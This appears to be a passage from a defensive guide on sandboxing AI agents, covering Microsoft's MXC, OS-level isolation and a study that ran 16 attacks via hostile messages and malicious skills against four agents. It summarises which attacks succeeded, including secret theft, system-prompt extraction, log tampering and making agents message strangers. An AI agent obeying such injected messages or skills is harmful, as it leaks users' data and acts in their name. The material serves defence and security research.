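In June 2026 Microsoft released a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a set of tools that let developers isolate an agent or the code it writes. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two forms of isolation on Windows. Process isolation limits the files and websites a program can reach while it runs in the user's environment. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account and keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Microsoft says this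 reduces the risk of fake windows and injected keystrokes, which are two of the best ways for malware to control an agent. The first version supported only background sessions, so it did not suit agents that need to see a desktop.

The preview was immature. Origin examined its source code and counted ten isolation methods, many marked experimental. The project's documentation warned developers not to treat any of its profiles as security boundaries.

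MXC became generally available on 7 October. The developers had removed the warning a day earlier without changing any of the isolation methods, according to dsebastien's public notes on the software, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. dsebastien recommends treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not as a barrier to a determined attacker. On Windows, MXC uses process isolation by default but can use separate sessions instead. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that companies will "soon" be able to manage the process containers centrally.

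The most developed part of MXC protects the machine from the agent. Separate accounts and sessions would protect better against the converter, but it is unclear whether the agent workspace has left preview or how many popular agents can run in it. OpenClaw's gateway can now use MXC on Windows, but Microsoft did not specify in its announcement which form of isolation the gateway uses.

### Macs, Linux and Android

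MXC also runs on macOS and Linux, where it relies on the existing sandboxes Seatbelt and Bubblewrap. Both restrict what a program can reach, so they have the same limitation as process isolation on Windows. dsebastien notes that on macOS, MXC cannot limit an agent to a list of approved website names unless the developer adds a separate proxy.

Apple does not appear to offer a built-in agent account like Microsoft's. Ana could create an ordinary second account on a Mac or Linux computer and run the agent there, but she would have to set up the shared folders herself. On Linux, a background agent can run as a service under its own account, as web servers and databases have for decades.

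macOS does have one protection that works between programs on the same account. Since macOS 14, released in 2023, it has asked the user before an app opens the private storage of a sandboxed app from another developer. An agent packaged that way could keep its login and history out of the converter's easy reach. Many coding agents are not packaged that way, because they need to run programmers' tools and open projects all over the disk.

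Android comes closest to solving the problem by default because it gives each app its own user ID. A malicious app could still try to mislead an agent through a shared document or message.

### Four agents tested as operating systems

Separate accounts are an old operating system technique, and other old ones may also be useful. Pirch and colleagues compare each part of an agent with part of an operating system. In their comparison, the model is an untrusted user, and the agent's own software is the kernel. Tools are system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and sometimes code, are programs. The text the model is working with is memory, and the gateway is the network connection.

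The comparison implies that the agent's software should enforce its rules even when an attacker controls the model, just as a kernel does when a user runs a malicious program. The researchers tested this with 16 attacks on four agents. OpenClaw is the standard example, IronClaw is a rewrite with security as a main goal, Nanobot has a deliberately small core, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with extra restrictions.

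Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every test. The attacks came from a person who could message the agent or from a malicious skill. A monitor attached to the kernel recorded what happened, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's account of its actions. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| What the attack tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
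|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking injected commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 succeeded | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Keeping users' and skills' data apart | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protecting the agent's code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limiting messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protecting logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
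| All attacks that applied | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. All five attacks on the agent's code, settings and secrets worked against OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default, while at most one worked against each of the other agents. NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw without changing it, so comparing the two shows the wrapper's effect. The wrapper blocked five attacks, including the theft of a secret from the user's home folder, but a gap in it let an attacker extract the system prompt.

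Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's low total to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. Nanobot had the same total, although more of the attacks applied to it. The researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, so users who keep the default may get a worse result.

Two attacks worked on all four agents. One person could obtain a secret that another had given the agent, and an attacker could make the agent message a stranger. The first matters little to Ana unless she lets her clients message her agent. The second matters more, because an attacker could use it to send out her data or contact people in her name.

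The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated them with GPT-5.5, six of the seven successful attacks on IronClaw still worked, but only five of the 16 on OpenClaw did. They did not tailor the prompts to GPT-5.5, partly to save money, so a determined attacker might do better. The researchers conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks. The IronClaw results fit that conclusion, but on OpenClaw the stronger model evidently prevented most of the attacks.

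Based on their comparison, the researchers recommend that an agent have a fixed set of approved tools, so that a skill cannot quietly replace one, and that each tool see only the information it needs. Skills should declare the permissions they want. Limits on outgoing traffic should cover every route, including email and chat, because an attacker will use any route left open. Logs should go somewhere the model and its tools cannot edit. The researchers note that existing agents have many of these protections, but no agent has them all.

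The study is only partly relevant to the converter. It assumes that the attacker has no direct access to the computer or its files, and that the user has paired the agent with the right person. The first assumption fails as soon as the converter runs. The results show how well these agents resist hostile messages and skills, but the agents would probably do much worse if the attacker could also edit their files.

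The comparison with a kernel fails for the same reason. The processor prevents ordinary programs from changing a real kernel's memory, but nothing comparable protects an agent's software when it runs under Ana's account. A separate account would provide some of that protection, because the agent's list of approved tools and its logs could then belong to an account that the converter does not control.

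### Orders from an infected account

Even a protected agent has to accept instructions from Ana's account, where the converter also runs. Suppose the agent has its own account and accepts tasks through a chat window on her desktop. The converter cannot read the agent's login, but it may be able to type a request into the window or connect to the agent as Ana.

The agent could accept routine tasks this way and require approval from another device for anything serious. For example, before changing a client's live website, it could send the exact command to Ana's phone, where the converter can't approve it. The approval would still have to include a hash of any script the command runs.

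A remote machine has the same problem with orders, but it protects the agent's files even if Ana gives the converter her administrator password. Windows 365 for Agents, which is already on sale, runs each agent on a PC in Microsoft's cloud that a company can discard after an attack. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) presents these Cloud PCs as workspaces for people and their agents. The service is for companies that manage many agents, so Ana would more likely rent an ordinary server and maintain it herself.

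Brooker (2026) describes another cloud design, in which the agent runs in a sealed environment and can reach the outside world only through a gateway. The gateway controls which tools the agent has, as well as applying the usual rules about how it may use them. Ana could let her agent publish updates to a client's website but give it no tool for exporting the customer database. The converter could still request an unwanted update in her name, but it could not get the agent to export the database, however convincing the request.
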